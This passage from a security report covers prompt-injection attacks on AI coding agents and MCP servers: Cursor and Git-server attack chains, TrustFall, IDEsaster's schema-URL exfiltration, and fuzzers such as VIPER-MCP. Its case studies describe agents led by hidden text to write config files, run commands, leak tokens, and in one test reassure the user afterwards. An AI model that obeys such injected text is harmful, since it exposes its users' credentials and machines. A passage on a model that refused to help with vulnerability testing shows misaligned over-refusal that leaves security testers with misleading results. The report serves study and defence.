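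The victim in Abu's example had connected Cursor to Slack, a workplace chat service, through an ordinary MCP server. An attacker posted a message in a public Slack channel. When Cursor fetched the message, its text led the agent to "improve" the server list by adding an entry, and Cursor ran the entry's command. Abu used a harmless command that created an empty file.

MITRE's official record, *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), gives a somewhat different reason for the missing approval. According to the record, Cursor required approval to edit an existing dotfile (a file or folder whose name starts with a full stop) but not to create a new one. An attacker could therefore use the flaw if the workspace did not yet contain `.cursor/mcp.json`. Abu's account concerns the list in the user's home directory and an approval that came too late, but in both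 accounts Cursor wrote the file before anyone had approved it.

Abu reported the flaw on 7 July 2025, and Cursor merged a fix the next day. He gives 1.3 as the fixed version, but MITRE gives 1.3.9. A related record, GCVE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable prompt injection via Editor Special Files* (2025), covers the same kind of attack through the editor's own files.

Cursor's protection of these files then failed again because its check for sensitive file names was case-sensitive, a flaw that Geordie AI's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in Cursor AI Code Editor* describes as CVE-2025-59944. Windows and macOS normally ignore case in file names, so an attacker could change the capitalisation and still reach the protected file. Version 1.7 fixed this, but users need at least 3.0 because of the later symbolic link flaws.

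A list of protected names is hard to get right, partly because it has to be complete and match names the same way the file system does. A safer design keeps the active configuration somewhere the agent can't write, and requires the user's approval before starting any command that is new or has changed.

An attacker can also supply the configuration file without making the agent write it. In research called TrustFall, the security company Adversa AI put a tool configuration into a repository, so victims saved it to their own disks when they downloaded the repository. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI all started the programs named in such files after the user accepted one trust prompt, which defaulted to yes in all four tools.

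In TrustFall, the only thing left to chance is whether the user presses Enter once at a prompt. The prompts varied in detail. Gemini CLI listed the programs by name, whereas Claude Code, from version 2.1, asked only whether the user trusted the folder. An earlier Claude Code prompt had warned that the project could run code through MCP and offered to open it with MCP disabled.

On an automated build server, Claude Code has no terminal in which to show the prompt, so the attack works without a keypress. According to Help Net Security, an outsider could include the configuration in a proposed code change, and the program would start when the build ran on that change. Adversa AI's demonstration sent the server's environment variables to another address. Teams that run an agent on outside contributions should keep passwords and access tokens out of that job.

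### Two MCP servers in one chain

Anthropic publishes a reference MCP server for Git, `mcp-server-git`, as well as the one for files. The user starts it with a `--repository` option that names the project it may work on. While reading its code, a researcher at the security company Cyata noticed that the server never compared this option with the `repo_path` argument in a tool call. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* sets out three flaws:

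| Flaw | What the server allowed | Fix | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68145 | Git operations on any repository the account could reach | Checks the path against `--repository` | 2025.12.18 |
| CVE-2025-68143 | Creating a repository in any directory with `git_init` | Removes the tool | 2025.9.25 |
| CVE-2025-68144 | Passing extra options to Git through an argument | Rejects values that start with a dash, and checks that the value names a real Git reference | 2025.12.18 |

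The version numbers come from The Hacker News (2026), GCVE's *mcp-server-git's unrestricted git_init tool allows repository creation at arbitrary filesystem locations* (2025) and GitLab's advisory on CVE-2025-68144 (2025). Version 2025.12.18 and later versions of mcp-server-git fix all three vulnerabilities.

The first two flaws let an attacker read files that had never been under version control. The agent could turn the directory containing the user's login keys into a repository, then use Git commands to bring the contents into the model's context. Cyata notes that this involved "no direct exfiltration", since the Git server could not send the keys to anyone. To obtain them, the attacker would have needed a second tool or a reply they could see.

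The third flaw shows why control of the content matters. Git's `diff` command, which lists the differences between versions of a file, has an option to save its output to a file. An attacker could pass that option through `git_diff` to overwrite `.bashrc`, a shell start-up file like `.zshrc`. The file was writable, and the shell would run its contents when the user next opened a terminal. But the output was usually empty, so the attack would erase the file's contents without running any code.

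To run code, Cyata needed a tool that could write text of the attacker's choice. Anthropic's filesystem server can do this, and so can the file tools built into many editors. The researchers first considered Git hooks, scripts that Git runs at certain moments, such as before a commit. Hooks didn't work because Git runs them only if they have execute permission, which none of the available tools set.

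They then found Git's filters. A project can define a "clean" filter, a command that Git runs on a file when the user adds it to the next commit. Git reads the command as text from `.git/config` and passes it to the shell, so the configuration file doesn't need execute permission.

The complete chain combined the Git and filesystem servers, using each for what the other could not do. The agent called `git_init` to create a repository in a directory where the filesystem server could write. It then used the filesystem server to add the filter, along with a rule applying it to certain files, a script, and a file that matched the rule. Finally, it called `git_add` on that file, and Git ran the attacker's command.

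| Condition | Filesystem server | Git server |
|---|---|---|
| Writable target | Yes, in its allowed directories | Yes, but mostly Git's own files |
| Control of the content | Full | Very little |
| A program that interprets the file | None of its own | Git |
| A trigger | None of its own | `git_add` |

The Hacker News describes all three flaws as part of this chain, but Cyata's steps do not use the argument injection. They need `git_init`, the missing path check, and a tool for writing files.

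### Why separate reviews miss the problem

The filesystem server writes text files in permitted directories and never runs them. The Git server runs Git but offers hardly any control over the contents of the Git configuration. A reviewer who examined either server alone could reasonably approve it, at least on the question of code execution. The danger appears when one agent has both servers and they can reach the same directory.

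In an ordinary application, a programmer has to write the code that passes a file from one component to another, and a colleague can review that code. In an agent, the model makes the connection at run time, possibly on an attacker's instructions, so there is no such code to review. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of tools. An agent with 30 tools has 435 possible pairs, not counting chains of three or more.

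The fixes to the Git server block access to directories it was not meant to reach, but they do not change what the filesystem server may write. If a user gives both servers access to the same project, the filesystem server may still be able to edit that project's `.git/config`, and a later Git command would read it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server* reports that Cyata advises users to update and to review which servers they combine, especially Git and filesystem servers. If an agent needs both, the filesystem server should refuse writes inside `.git`.

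Anthropic was slow to accept the problem. Cyata reported the missing path check and the `git_init` flaw on 24 June 2025, and the next day the report was marked "informative", a status for reports that need no fix. On 6 July, Cyata sent a second report with the argument injection and the code execution chain, which showed what the missing path check could lead to. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July, accepted it on 10 September and assigned the three CVE numbers on 17 December.

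### IDEsaster and the editor's own features

The second component in such a chain doesn't have to be an agent tool. Ari Marzouk spent about six months studying AI features in integrated development environments (IDEs). The Hacker News (2025) reported in December that he had found more than 30 flaws, 24 of them with CVE numbers, and had named them IDEsaster. The affected products include Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Kiro, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline.

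Marzouk's attacks have three stages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'*. First, hidden instructions reach the model through a README, a rule file for the agent, a file name or the output of a malicious MCP server. The agent then uses its tools in a legitimate way, for example to write a file in the project. Finally, an older feature of the editor reacts to that file and either sends data out or runs code.

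His data-theft example uses JSON, a common text format for settings and data. A JSON file can give the web address of a schema, a separate document that describes what the file should contain. Editors download the schema automatically to suggest field names and mark errors. If the agent reads a secret and writes it into the schema's address as a parameter, the editor's request sends the secret to whoever owns the server.

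The agent never uses a network tool in this attack. It reads one file and writes another, possibly both inside the workspace, and the editor makes the request as part of its normal operation. So a confirmation on the agent's fetch tool, like the one VS Code added after the token thefts, doesn't stop the attack. The requested web address can hold a password or an access token, though an attacker would have to send a large file in pieces.

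The feature was fairly harmless while only people edited these files. A programmer who typed a schema address had usually chosen to contact that server, and wouldn't have put a password in the address. An agent can add an address because it followed instructions in a stranger's README. Code editors could deal with this by asking the user before they contact a new server for a schema, whichever program wrote the address. VS Code users can turn off schema downloads with the `json.schemaDownload.enable` setting, but this protects them only as long as the agent can't turn downloads back on.

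The code execution attacks work in a similar way. Editor settings can contain the path of a program for the editor to run, such as one that checks code for errors, so an agent that can change the setting can choose the program. In the Copilot flaw, too, an ordinary settings file gave the agent more power than its user had agreed to.

Marzouk told The Hacker News he was most surprised that "multiple universal attack chains affected each and every AI IDE tested". The count of 30 flaws overstates their variety because many AI editors are built on the same underlying software, so one feature can produce a separate flaw, with its own CVE number, in each editor. "Universal" refers only to the products he tested.

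No single update fixes IDEsaster, because each vendor has to repair its own product. Of the more than 30 flaws, six or slightly more had no CVE number in December 2025, and a dependency scanner can't find those. Users have to read the vendor's release notes or ask whether the editor still fetches remote schemas and applies changed settings without approval.

### Where escalation fails

The attempt with Git hooks failed because the new file lacked execute permission, but Cyata got past this obstacle within the same project. A tool that overwrites an existing script in place normally avoids it, since the script keeps its execute permission. Other barriers are stronger, but each blocks only a particular condition.

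A read-only disk removes the first condition for every file on it. Attempts to write the Startup folder script, the Copilot setting and the Git filter would all fail. But most agents need some writable space, and if that space contains a project with its own settings, the attack through those settings remains possible. A read-only disk also doesn't stop an agent from reading files.

Running the agent under an account with limited permissions protects files that belong to other accounts and to the system, but it helps only if that account is separate from the user's. Copilot and Cursor ran with the developer's ordinary permissions, which covered the project settings, login keys and cloud credentials, so an attacker did not need administrator access.

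Sometimes no program interprets the file. A script in a folder of holiday photographs does not run, and neither does a `.bashrc` file on a server account that nobody logs in to. This barrier is the least reliable because it can disappear without any change to the agent. A colleague might add a nightly job that runs every script in a folder, or an update might make the editor read a new kind of settings file.

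Blocking the network prevents the JSON schema attack and the two thefts of the GitHub token, if the block covers the editor as well as the agent's tools. It doesn't stop a public bot from printing a key in its reply, or an agent from saving the key in a file that its user later publishes. Code execution also remains possible. The program in the TrustFall demonstration would have failed because it downloaded its main part from the internet, but an attacker who can write whole files could include that part from the start.

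The network block and a separate account work well together for an agent that handles both private files and untrusted text. The account limits what an attacker can steal, and the block removes the easiest way to send it out.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

The Copilot, Cursor and Git server chains, TrustFall and the Copilot token thefts are all researchers' demonstrations. Rehberger, Abu and Cyata describe tests on their own machines and name no victims. IDEsaster also came from a researcher looking for flaws, and there is no public evidence that criminals have used its attacks.

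Official labels support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's assessment that nobody had exploited the Copilot flaw and that exploitation was "less likely". It also lists an EPSS score of about 2.6%, a statistical estimate of the chance that attackers will use the flaw in the next 30 days.

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, listed exploitation as "none" for both the Copilot and Cursor flaws. In CISA's scheme, "none" means no known attack and no public demonstration. Yet Rehberger had published videos of the Copilot attack, and the Copilot label was still "none" when GCVE updated its copy of the record in February 2026. CISA made the Cursor entry on 5 August 2025, within a day of the record's publication. Both entries look like early assessments that nobody revised, so they are weak evidence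 about exploitation in the months that followed.

Victims might not notice such an attack. In GitHub's first test, the injected text told Copilot to reassure the user after sending the token. A thief's use of a valid token looks much like the owner's, and a malicious change to a settings file looks like any other edit. Someone who suspects an attack can look for an approval setting they didn't enable, MCP servers they didn't add, filters in `.git/config`, and, as Cyata suggests, `.git` directories in folders that aren't projects. Finding none of these is only weak evidence that no attack happened, because an attacker who has run code can also restore the files.

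## How the flaws are found

The flaws described so far are public because researchers went looking for them, often by reading the code. Software can now do part of this work, and some programs also test whether an attacker could get a real model to make the dangerous call.

### Reading the code by hand

To review an agent or MCP server by hand, start with the list of tools that the model can call. Then mark every argument as untrusted and follow each one through the code to see whether it reaches a file operation. Here is a made-up tool:

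```python
@tool
def room_history(room: str, length: int):
    """Return the end of a chat room's history."""
    log = find_log(room)
    return log.read_text()[-length:]

def find_log(name):
    return LOG_DIR / f"{name}.txt"
```

Both arguments are untrusted, but the reviewer can ignore `length`, which only sets how much text the tool returns. `find_log` receives `room` under a new name, builds a path with it and returns the path to `room_history`, which opens the file. Nothing checks that the path is inside `LOG_DIR`, so a `room` value containing `../` can reach text files in other directories. Neither the tool's name nor its description mentions files.

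A reviewer can also start from the file operations and work backwards. This is often quicker in a large program, and it finds file access that doesn't begin with a tool argument, such as that in LangChain's prompt loader.

Human reviewers have a large advantage over automated tools because they can compare the code with its documented behaviour. That is how Cyata's researcher found the missing `--repository` check in Anthropic's Git server. No single line of that code was wrong, and only someone who knew what the option was for would have noticed the missing check. Manual review takes time, though, and most of the tens of thousands of MCP servers on GitHub will never get a careful reading.

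### What a taint alert proves

Static taint analysis follows arguments automatically, without running the program. The software builds a graph from the source code showing how values flow through assignments and function calls. The analyst lists the sources, the sinks and the sanitisers, which are checks or conversions that make a value safe. The software reports every path from a source to a sink that doesn't pass through a sanitiser. In the example, it would report the path from `room` to `read_text`.

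The results depend on the lists of sinks and sanitisers. If a file function is missing from the list of sinks, the analysis can't find flaws that use it. If the list of sanitisers is too broad, the analysis will treat a faulty path check as a good one. A Python program can also choose which function to call while it is running, and the analysis may be unable to trace the data past that point.

Static analysis can miss many flaws and report many false ones. In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran LLMSmith, an earlier static tool, on 20 open-source agents. It reported 10 real flaws and 332 false ones. In some of the false reports, the user had no control over the value at the sink. In others, LLMSmith had linked functions that don't call each other or had failed to recognise a developer's own check. It also missed 25 known flaws, 16 of them because its list had only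 three sinks, none of which opens files. LLMSmith is crude because it matches function names as text, and better analysis software produces fewer false alarms.

Even a correct alert shows only what the code would do if it received a dangerous value. In an agent, the model must first choose the affected tool, perhaps from a dozen similar ones, and then pass the value unchanged in the right argument. Static analysis can't predict either step. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports taint paths across 75 open-source repositories, but developers had confirmed only seven vulnerabilities. Some of that gap may be due to developers not replying.

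An alert is usually enough reason for a tool's developer to add a path check, because that takes less work than arguing about whether a model would ever send `../`. A researcher who wants to report flaws to a hundred different projects needs better evidence.

### From an alert to a working test

Sun and colleagues built VIPER-MCP to produce that evidence for MCP servers written in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. It looks for path traversal, server-side request forgery and command injection, in which input becomes part of a shell command. It first analyses the server's code, then tests each alert by sending prompts to an agent connected to the running server.

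The code analysis uses CodeQL, a GitHub system for searching a program's structure with queries. Sun and colleagues wrote 1,232 lines of queries, which mark the parameters of tool handlers as sources and treat resolving a path to its canonical form as a sanitiser. An alert gives two places in the code, for example lines 40 and 212 of `index.ts`, but not the name of the tool. The next stage requires that name because each test prompt has to lead the agent to one particular tool.

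VIPER-MCP uses a second set of queries, which Sun and colleagues call anchor queries, to identify the functions involved in an alert. Some list every function in the program with its first and last lines, and VIPER-MCP picks the smallest function that contains the start of the alert. Others repeat the data-flow search and record the functions at both ends of the path, which confirms the alert independently. VIPER-MCP combines the results into a short chain that names the tool, the class of flaw and the line number. If several tools could be the entry point, it makes a chain for each.

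For each chain, an LLM receives the tool's schema and the relevant code and writes four test prompts in different styles. VIPER-MCP runs all four and keeps the best one. In each later round, it picks a promising prompt, has an LLM write four revisions, runs them and keeps the best.

If a prompt fails because the agent chose the wrong tool, VIPER-MCP rewrites the request but keeps its goal. If the agent called the right tool but the dangerous value didn't reach the sink, VIPER-MCP keeps the request and changes the value. Revising everything at once could spoil the part that already worked.

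Another LLM scores each prompt after its run. The structure score, from 0 to 10, measures whether the agent called the intended tool. The parameter score, also from 0 to 10, measures how far the value got towards the sink. VIPER-MCP combines them into a fitness value:

```
F = S_str + S_par − ρ − κ
```

`S_str` is the structure score and `S_par` is the parameter score. The penalty `ρ` grows by 0.5 each time VIPER-MCP picks this prompt for revision, and `κ` grows by 0.5 each time it picks any prompt for the same chain. The penalties keep the search from using its whole budget on one prompt that scores well but never succeeds.

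For example, suppose VIPER-MCP has twice picked a prompt that scores 10 for structure and 3 for parameters, and has picked no other prompt for that chain. Both penalties are then 1, so the prompt's fitness is 11. A fresh prompt for another chain scores 8 and 2, so its fitness is 10. VIPER-MCP chooses at random among the five fittest prompts, weighting each by its fitness minus the lowest fitness in the pool, plus 1. If the pool holds only these two prompts, the weights are 2 and 1, so VIPER-MCP picks the older prompt two times in three. Without the penalties, it would do so four times in five.

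The scores can't rely on the agent's own account, since a model may claim to have read a file it never opened. VIPER-MCP therefore attaches a monitor to the sink functions when the server starts. Whenever the server calls one, the monitor records the arguments and whether they include the attacker's value.

Finally, another LLM judges how far the attack got. It normally counts a test as successful once the attacker's value reaches the sink, even if the operation then fails, for instance because the file doesn't exist. When counting new flaws, Sun and colleagues also required a visible effect.

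### What the scan of 39,884 repositories found

Sun and colleagues collected 47,647 repositories from GitHub and kept 39,884 after removing those that were not MCP servers or used other programming languages. VIPER-MCP, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4, found 106 previously unknown flaws with a visible effect. These flaws had received 67 CVE numbers by the time of the paper.

The paper's list of flaws with CVE numbers has 66 rows. Of these, 34 are command injection, 23 are path traversal, eight are request forgery, and one combines request forgery with path traversal. Path traversal therefore appears in 24 rows, or 36%. This probably understates how often attackers get in through a file path, because some of the command injections also start with one. In bytebot, an agent that operates a desktop, for example, the file-writing tool put the path into a shell command that ran with administrator rights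 inside a container.

The paper masks the CVE numbers and does not identify the versions that fix the flaws, so anyone who uses a listed server has to look for the matching advisory in that project's repository or ask the maintainer.

VIPER-MCP found one flaw for every 376 repositories, but the true rate is probably higher. The tool can only test a server that it can start, and some servers need accounts or outside services that the scan didn't have. It also doesn't test for other classes of flaw.

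### How far to trust the error rates

Sun and colleagues measured VIPER-MCP's mistakes by running it on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that two experts had judged clean. They compared it with two existing scanners. MCPSafetyScanner uses AI agents to probe a running server without guidance from its code. Cisco's MCP Scanner mainly checks tool descriptions and other information about the server.

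| Scanner | False alarms among 130 clean servers | Misses among 130 vulnerable servers |
|---|---|---|
| MCPSafetyScanner | 56 (43.1%) | 83 (63.8%) |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 32 (24.6%) | 95 (73.1%) |
| VIPER-MCP | 0 | 10 (7.7%) |

VIPER-MCP reports a flaw only after a dangerous value has reached a sink in a live test, which makes its zero false alarms less surprising. The true false-alarm rate could still be above zero. If it were 2.3%, a sample of 130 clean servers would produce no false alarms about one time in 20.

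A false-positive rate of 2.3% would have produced roughly 900 false reports in the scan of 39,884 repositories, far more than the 106 flaws that Sun and colleagues announced. The true rate is probably well below 2.3%, unless they discarded many reports before counting. They don't say how many reports the scan produced.

The published miss rate is less reliable. VIPER-MCP had discovered the flaws in 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers, so about half of the test mostly measures whether it can find the same flaws again. The other 63 servers had flaws that were already public. Sun and colleagues attribute the 10 misses to classes of flaw that VIPER-MCP doesn't look for, such as SQL injection, which suggests that all 10 were among those 63. If so, it missed about 16% of them, twice the published rate. The true rate may be higher still, because the test included only servers that the researchers had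 managed to run.

The choice of servers also puts the other two scanners at a disadvantage, since half of the flaws are ones that VIPER-MCP is known to be able to find. Cisco's scanner didn't look inside the handlers, where these flaws are. The gap between the scanners is too large for these disadvantages to explain fully, but the exact percentages are a poor basis for choosing a scanner.

Sun and colleagues also switched off parts of VIPER-MCP to see how much each contributed. The full version found flaws in 120 of the 130 servers. It found them in 85 without anchor queries, 86 with one kind of revision instead of two, and 77 when it picked prompts at random instead of by fitness. The same bias applies here, because the test set includes flaws that the full version had found but none that only a reduced version would have found. Still, a drop of at least 34 servers is good evidence that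 all three parts help.

In a random sample of 500 servers, a full test took 15 minutes per server on average. Code analysis took less than a minute and a half of that, and writing, running and scoring prompts took most of the rest. The test is quick enough for a maintainer to run before each release, but testing the whole collection would take about 430 days on one machine, so a scan of that size needs many machines in parallel.

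### When the model refuses to help with the test

VIPER-MCP's results depend heavily on which LLM writes and scores the test prompts. Sun and colleagues tried every combination of five models in that role and as the agent under test. The best combination, which used the smaller GPT-5.4-mini to write the prompts, found flaws in 88 servers, fewer than the 120 that GPT-5.4 had reached.

When Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the test prompts, VIPER-MCP found flaws in at most two of the 130 servers. Sun and colleagues attribute this to refusals, since the model had been trained not to write attacks. Someone who ran a scanner with such a model could easily mistake an empty report for evidence that the servers have no flaws. A sensible precaution is to run the scanner first on a server with a known flaw.

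Yet Claude Haiku 4.5 gave little protection as the agent under test. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the prompts, attacks through Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 83 servers, almost the same number as through the other models. A request to look into a problem with a project's messages is harder to recognise as an attack than a request to write one, even if it contains a hostile value.

Models interfered with many attempts. Besides replacing the project number in lanhu-mcp, they often added escape characters or removed suspicious ones. In one command injection case, the agent kept altering the value, and the test needed eight rounds to produce a visible effect. Such changes mostly stop crude attempts. They probably do little against a path such as `/home/ana/.ssh/config`, which contains nothing odd for the model to correct.

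Liu and colleagues confirmed that an attacker could exploit all 34 of the flaws they found. For 14 of these, they had to add text to overcome the model's instructions or refusals, which gives a rough idea of how often these hinder an attack.

### AgentFuzz, the forerunner

Liu and colleagues found those flaws with AgentFuzz, which they presented at USENIX Security 2025. They describe it as the first fuzzer for this kind of flaw in LLM agents. A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs and watches for signs of a flaw. VIPER-MCP's method closely resembles AgentFuzz's, including the two kinds of revision and the penalties for picking the same prompt too often.

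AgentFuzz tests complete agents that people use through a web service, whereas VIPER-MCP tests MCP servers. AgentFuzz finds the sinks in an agent's code and traces the calls that lead to each one. An LLM then writes a first prompt from the names of the classes and functions along each path. This works because developers tend to give tools descriptive names, and the agent's own model also uses those names to choose between tools.

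AgentFuzz scores each prompt by adding two measures and subtracting a penalty. The first measure is an LLM's judgement of how closely the functions that ran match the ones that lead to the sink. The second is one divided by the number of steps left between the run and the sink, so it is 0.5 for a prompt that stops two steps away and 0.1 for one that stops ten steps away. If AgentFuzz can't trace a route to the sink, the second measure is zero and only the LLM's judgement adds to the score.

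AgentFuzz uses a constraint solver to get past conditions in the code, which is more exact than asking an LLM to try again. Suppose a tool acts only if its argument contains the word `report:`. AgentFuzz runs the tool with an ordinary value, records the condition that stopped it and passes that condition to the solver, which calculates a value that satisfies it. AgentFuzz then finds the part of the prompt that the argument came from and replaces it with the new value.

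Liu and colleagues tested AgentFuzz on 20 popular open-source agents containing 828 calls to sinks. AgentFuzz spent up to five minutes on each. It reported 34 flaws in 14 of the agents, all of which they confirmed. They list 23 CVE numbers in most places but 27 in another.

The paper also gives an average of 122 minutes to discover a flaw. This figure is the total running time of 69 hours divided by 34. It can't be the time spent on any one flaw, given the five-minute limit.

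Liu and colleagues report that AgentFuzz caught 34 of 35 flaws (97%), but nobody knows how many flaws the 20 agents contain. The researchers checked 83 of the places AgentFuzz had cleared and found one real flaw. If the other cleared places are similar, AgentFuzz missed about 10 flaws and caught fewer than 80%. That estimate rests on a single case, so the number missed could be from one to about 50.

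The missed flaw was in an agent called Devika, which stored the attacker's text after one message and used it at the sink only after a second message in the same chat. AgentFuzz tests each prompt separately and doesn't look for this type of flaw.

The main text of the AgentFuzz paper does not report what share of the flaws are file flaws. The classes it names are code injection, command injection, SQL injection, request forgery and template injection, in which input becomes part of a page template that the server executes. AgentFuzz is therefore good evidence that fuzzing works on agents, but little evidence of how common file flaws are.

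### Flaws that appear only across several tools

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuzzer for attacks in which one tool prepares something for another, which VIPER-MCP and AgentFuzz are not designed to find. In one example, an agent searches for a software patch, downloads it, saves it as a file and runs it. Each step is a normal part of the task, but together they result in the agent running a stranger's code.

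ChainFuzzer starts with the tools whose arguments can reach a sink and works backwards to find other tools that could supply their input. It links two tools if one returns a value that the other accepts, such as a web address, or if one saves data somewhere the other can later read it, such as a file or database. Many of these links make no practical sense, so an LLM removes the sequences that no agent would plausibly follow.

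ChainFuzzer must then get an agent to carry out the whole sequence of tool calls. It runs a first prompt, compares the agent's calls with the intended ones and repairs the prompt where they differ. It accepts a prompt once the agent has followed the sequence five times in a row. In a sample of 200 sequences, the first prompts worked in 27% of runs and the repaired ones in 95%. ChainFuzzer inserts a harmful value only after it has accepted a prompt, and it changes the value's form if the model blocks it.

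Wu and colleagues ran ChainFuzzer on 20 open-source agents and agent frameworks with 998 tools between them. It found 2,388 candidate sequences and confirmed 365 flaws in 19 of the 20 programs. Of these flaws, 302 needed more than one tool. With the search for sequences turned off, it found only 63 flaws.

ChainFuzzer identified only 199 tools with a reachable sink, so some of them account for more than one of the 365 flaws. Two tool sequences that end in the same unsafe line of code may count as two flaws, although one repair would fix both. The finding that 83% of flaws need several tools therefore describes routes to a sink, which may not be separate mistakes.

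Unlike Sun and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also don't report excluding tools designed to run code, so the two studies' totals aren't comparable.

None of the 365 flaws are file flaws, but only because ChainFuzzer doesn't check for them. Its list of sinks covers commands, code, web requests, templates and database queries. It treats files only as a way to carry data from one tool to another, so a sequence that reads a private key and saves it in a public folder would not count as a flaw. Adding file functions to the list seems an obvious next step, but ChainFuzzer would also need a way to tell forbidden files from permitted ones.

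### An industry example

Endor Labs found the path flaw in OpenClaw's `apply_patch` tool by combining automated analysis with manual testing. According to Kennedy, its AI-assisted code analysis traced the file path from the text of a patch, through three functions that resolve it, to the calls that write and delete files. The analysis also showed that OpenClaw checked the path only if the user had configured a sandbox directory.

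Someone searching only for the path check would have found it and might have stopped looking. The analysis flagged the flaw on 3 February 2026, and Kennedy had a working attack the next day.

Getting the model to cooperate was the harder part. Kennedy tried ten approaches, and nine failed. In five cases the model wrote text without calling the tool, in three it refused, and in one it removed the `../` parts and wrote to a safe location. The tenth relied on OpenClaw's interface accepting a conversation history from the caller, though Kennedy says it didn't work every time. When a sandbox directory was configured, OpenClaw's own check blocked the write even after the model attempted it.

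This is a vendor's account of its own product, and Kennedy gives no figures for false alarms or missed flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* also relays Endor Labs' claim that traditional code analysis can't identify problems in the flow from an LLM to its tools. That claim is too strong, because CodeQL, the conventional analysis system used in VIPER-MCP's first stage, finds such flows once someone has written queries that treat tool arguments as untrusted.

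### What each method misses

| Method | What counts as a finding | File operations covered | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual review | A reviewer's judgement | All | Long or indirect routes through the code |
| Static taint analysis alone | A path from source to sink | Those on its list of sinks | Calls chosen at run time, faulty checks that it accepts as sanitisers |
| VIPER-MCP | An attacker's value that reaches a sink in a test | 202 functions | File access outside tool handlers, servers it can't start |
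| AgentFuzz | A test value that reaches a sink | None named in the main text | Flaws that need two messages |
| ChainFuzzer | A harmful effect at the end of a sequence of tools | None as sinks | Reads and writes of forbidden files |
| Endor Labs' analysis | A traced path, which a person then tests | At least writes and deletions | Unknown |

None of the three research tools is built to find mistakes in authorisation. Suppose a company's agent keeps every customer's invoices in `/data/invoices`, and its file tool correctly refuses any path outside that directory. If one customer requests another's invoice, the path passes the check and a taint analysis treats the value as properly sanitised, but the handler never checks who owns the invoice. Sun and colleagues say that VIPER-MCP doesn't cover logic flaws of this kind. A developer can find them by setting up two test accounts and trying to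 open one customer's files from the other's session.

Symbolic links are difficult for a different reason, which is that taint analysis follows values through a program, but a link is on the disk. Cyera's *Four New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* describes another gap between check and use, in a sandbox. The path the program handles is the same text whether or not an attacker swaps in a link. An analysis that accepts any resolved path as safe would probably also miss the faulty error handler in Anthropic's filesystem server.

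Ordinary tests, which don't need a model, are better suited to these cases. A developer can call the handler directly with an absolute path, a path containing `../`, a neighbouring directory with a similar name and a link that leads outside the workspace. All four calls should fail. To test for a change between check and use, the developer can pause the handler after the check, swap a directory for a link and let it continue. These tests run in seconds and produce the same result every time, so developers can repeat them after each code change.

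But they wouldn't have caught the Copilot flaw, which Rehberger found by hand, because the settings file was inside the workspace. The research tools in the table would probably have missed it too, since VIPER-MCP leaves out tools that do what their developers intended, and ChainFuzzer doesn't count file writes.

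## How these flaws are classified and scored

People rely on labels to find a confirmed flaw in a database, compare it with others and decide how soon to patch it, but the labels for the same flaw can differ a lot. MITRE's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026), the official record for the download helper that wrote to the Windows Startup folder, describes the flaw as a file write in its title and lists the weakness as path traversal. Action1's patch page, *CVE-2026-25592*, describes the same flaw as remote code execution.

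All three labels are defensible because each describes a different aspect of the vulnerability. "Path traversal" describes the flaw in the code, "file write" describes what the attacker gains first, and "code execution" describes what follows when Windows runs the file. None of them indicates how the attacker reaches the flaw, which could be through a prompt injection, an API request or a hostile repository.

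### Weakness types

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue that MITRE maintains, covers the first question. Each number stands for a type of mistake, and one number can cover flaws with very different results:

| CWE | Mistake | Example | Attacker gains | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-22, path traversal | The code doesn't keep a path inside the intended directory | Langroid's file tools | Read and write | Prompt injection or a user's own tool call |
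| CWE-22 | The same | LangChain's prompt loader | Read | API request or a prepared file |
| CWE-59, link following | The code opens a link without properly checking its target | Anthropic's filesystem server | Read and write | A link in an allowed directory |
| CWE-61, Unix symbolic link following | A narrower form of CWE-59 | Claude Code's sandbox flaw | Write | Prompt injection |
| CWE-73, external control of a file name or path | An outsider chooses which file the program uses | Semantic Kernel's download helper | Write, then execution | Prompt injection |
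| CWE-451, misleading user interface | A dialog misstates important information | GhostApproval | Consent to the wrong write | Repository |
| CWE-502, deserialisation of untrusted data | The program rebuilds objects from data an attacker can alter | LangGrinch | Secrets | Model output or API request |
| CWE-502 | The same | LangGraph's saved state | Execution | API request, with an SQL injection |

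The published records assign CWE-22 to the Langroid and LangChain flaws. The numbers in the other rows come from matching each flaw's mechanism to the CWE definitions, so an official record may give a different number. For example, GitHub assigned CWE-22 to the Semantic Kernel flaw, according to NVD, but CWE-22 applies when a path should stay inside a particular directory, and the download helper had no such directory. CWE-73 describes the unchecked path better. Neither number covers the attribute that accidentally exposed the helper to the model, which fits CWE-749, an exposed dangerous function.

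Analysts can also describe the same mistake in two ways. PraisonAI's `read_skill_file` tool opened any path it received, which looks like path traversal, but GCVE's *GHSA-GRRG-5CG9-58PF* (2026) describes a missing authorisation check. PraisonAI's ordinary file tool was limited to the workspace, and its tool for running skill scripts prompted for approval, but `read_skill_file` had neither restriction.

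Statistics based on labels are unreliable because one flaw can have several labels or identifiers. OSV lists both CWE-22 and its narrower form CWE-23 (relative path traversal) for Langroid, so adding up CWE entries counts that flaw twice. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-61783*, PraisonAI's `@file:` flaw has three identifiers, including CVE-2026-57129, in three databases.

### What the entries for AI add

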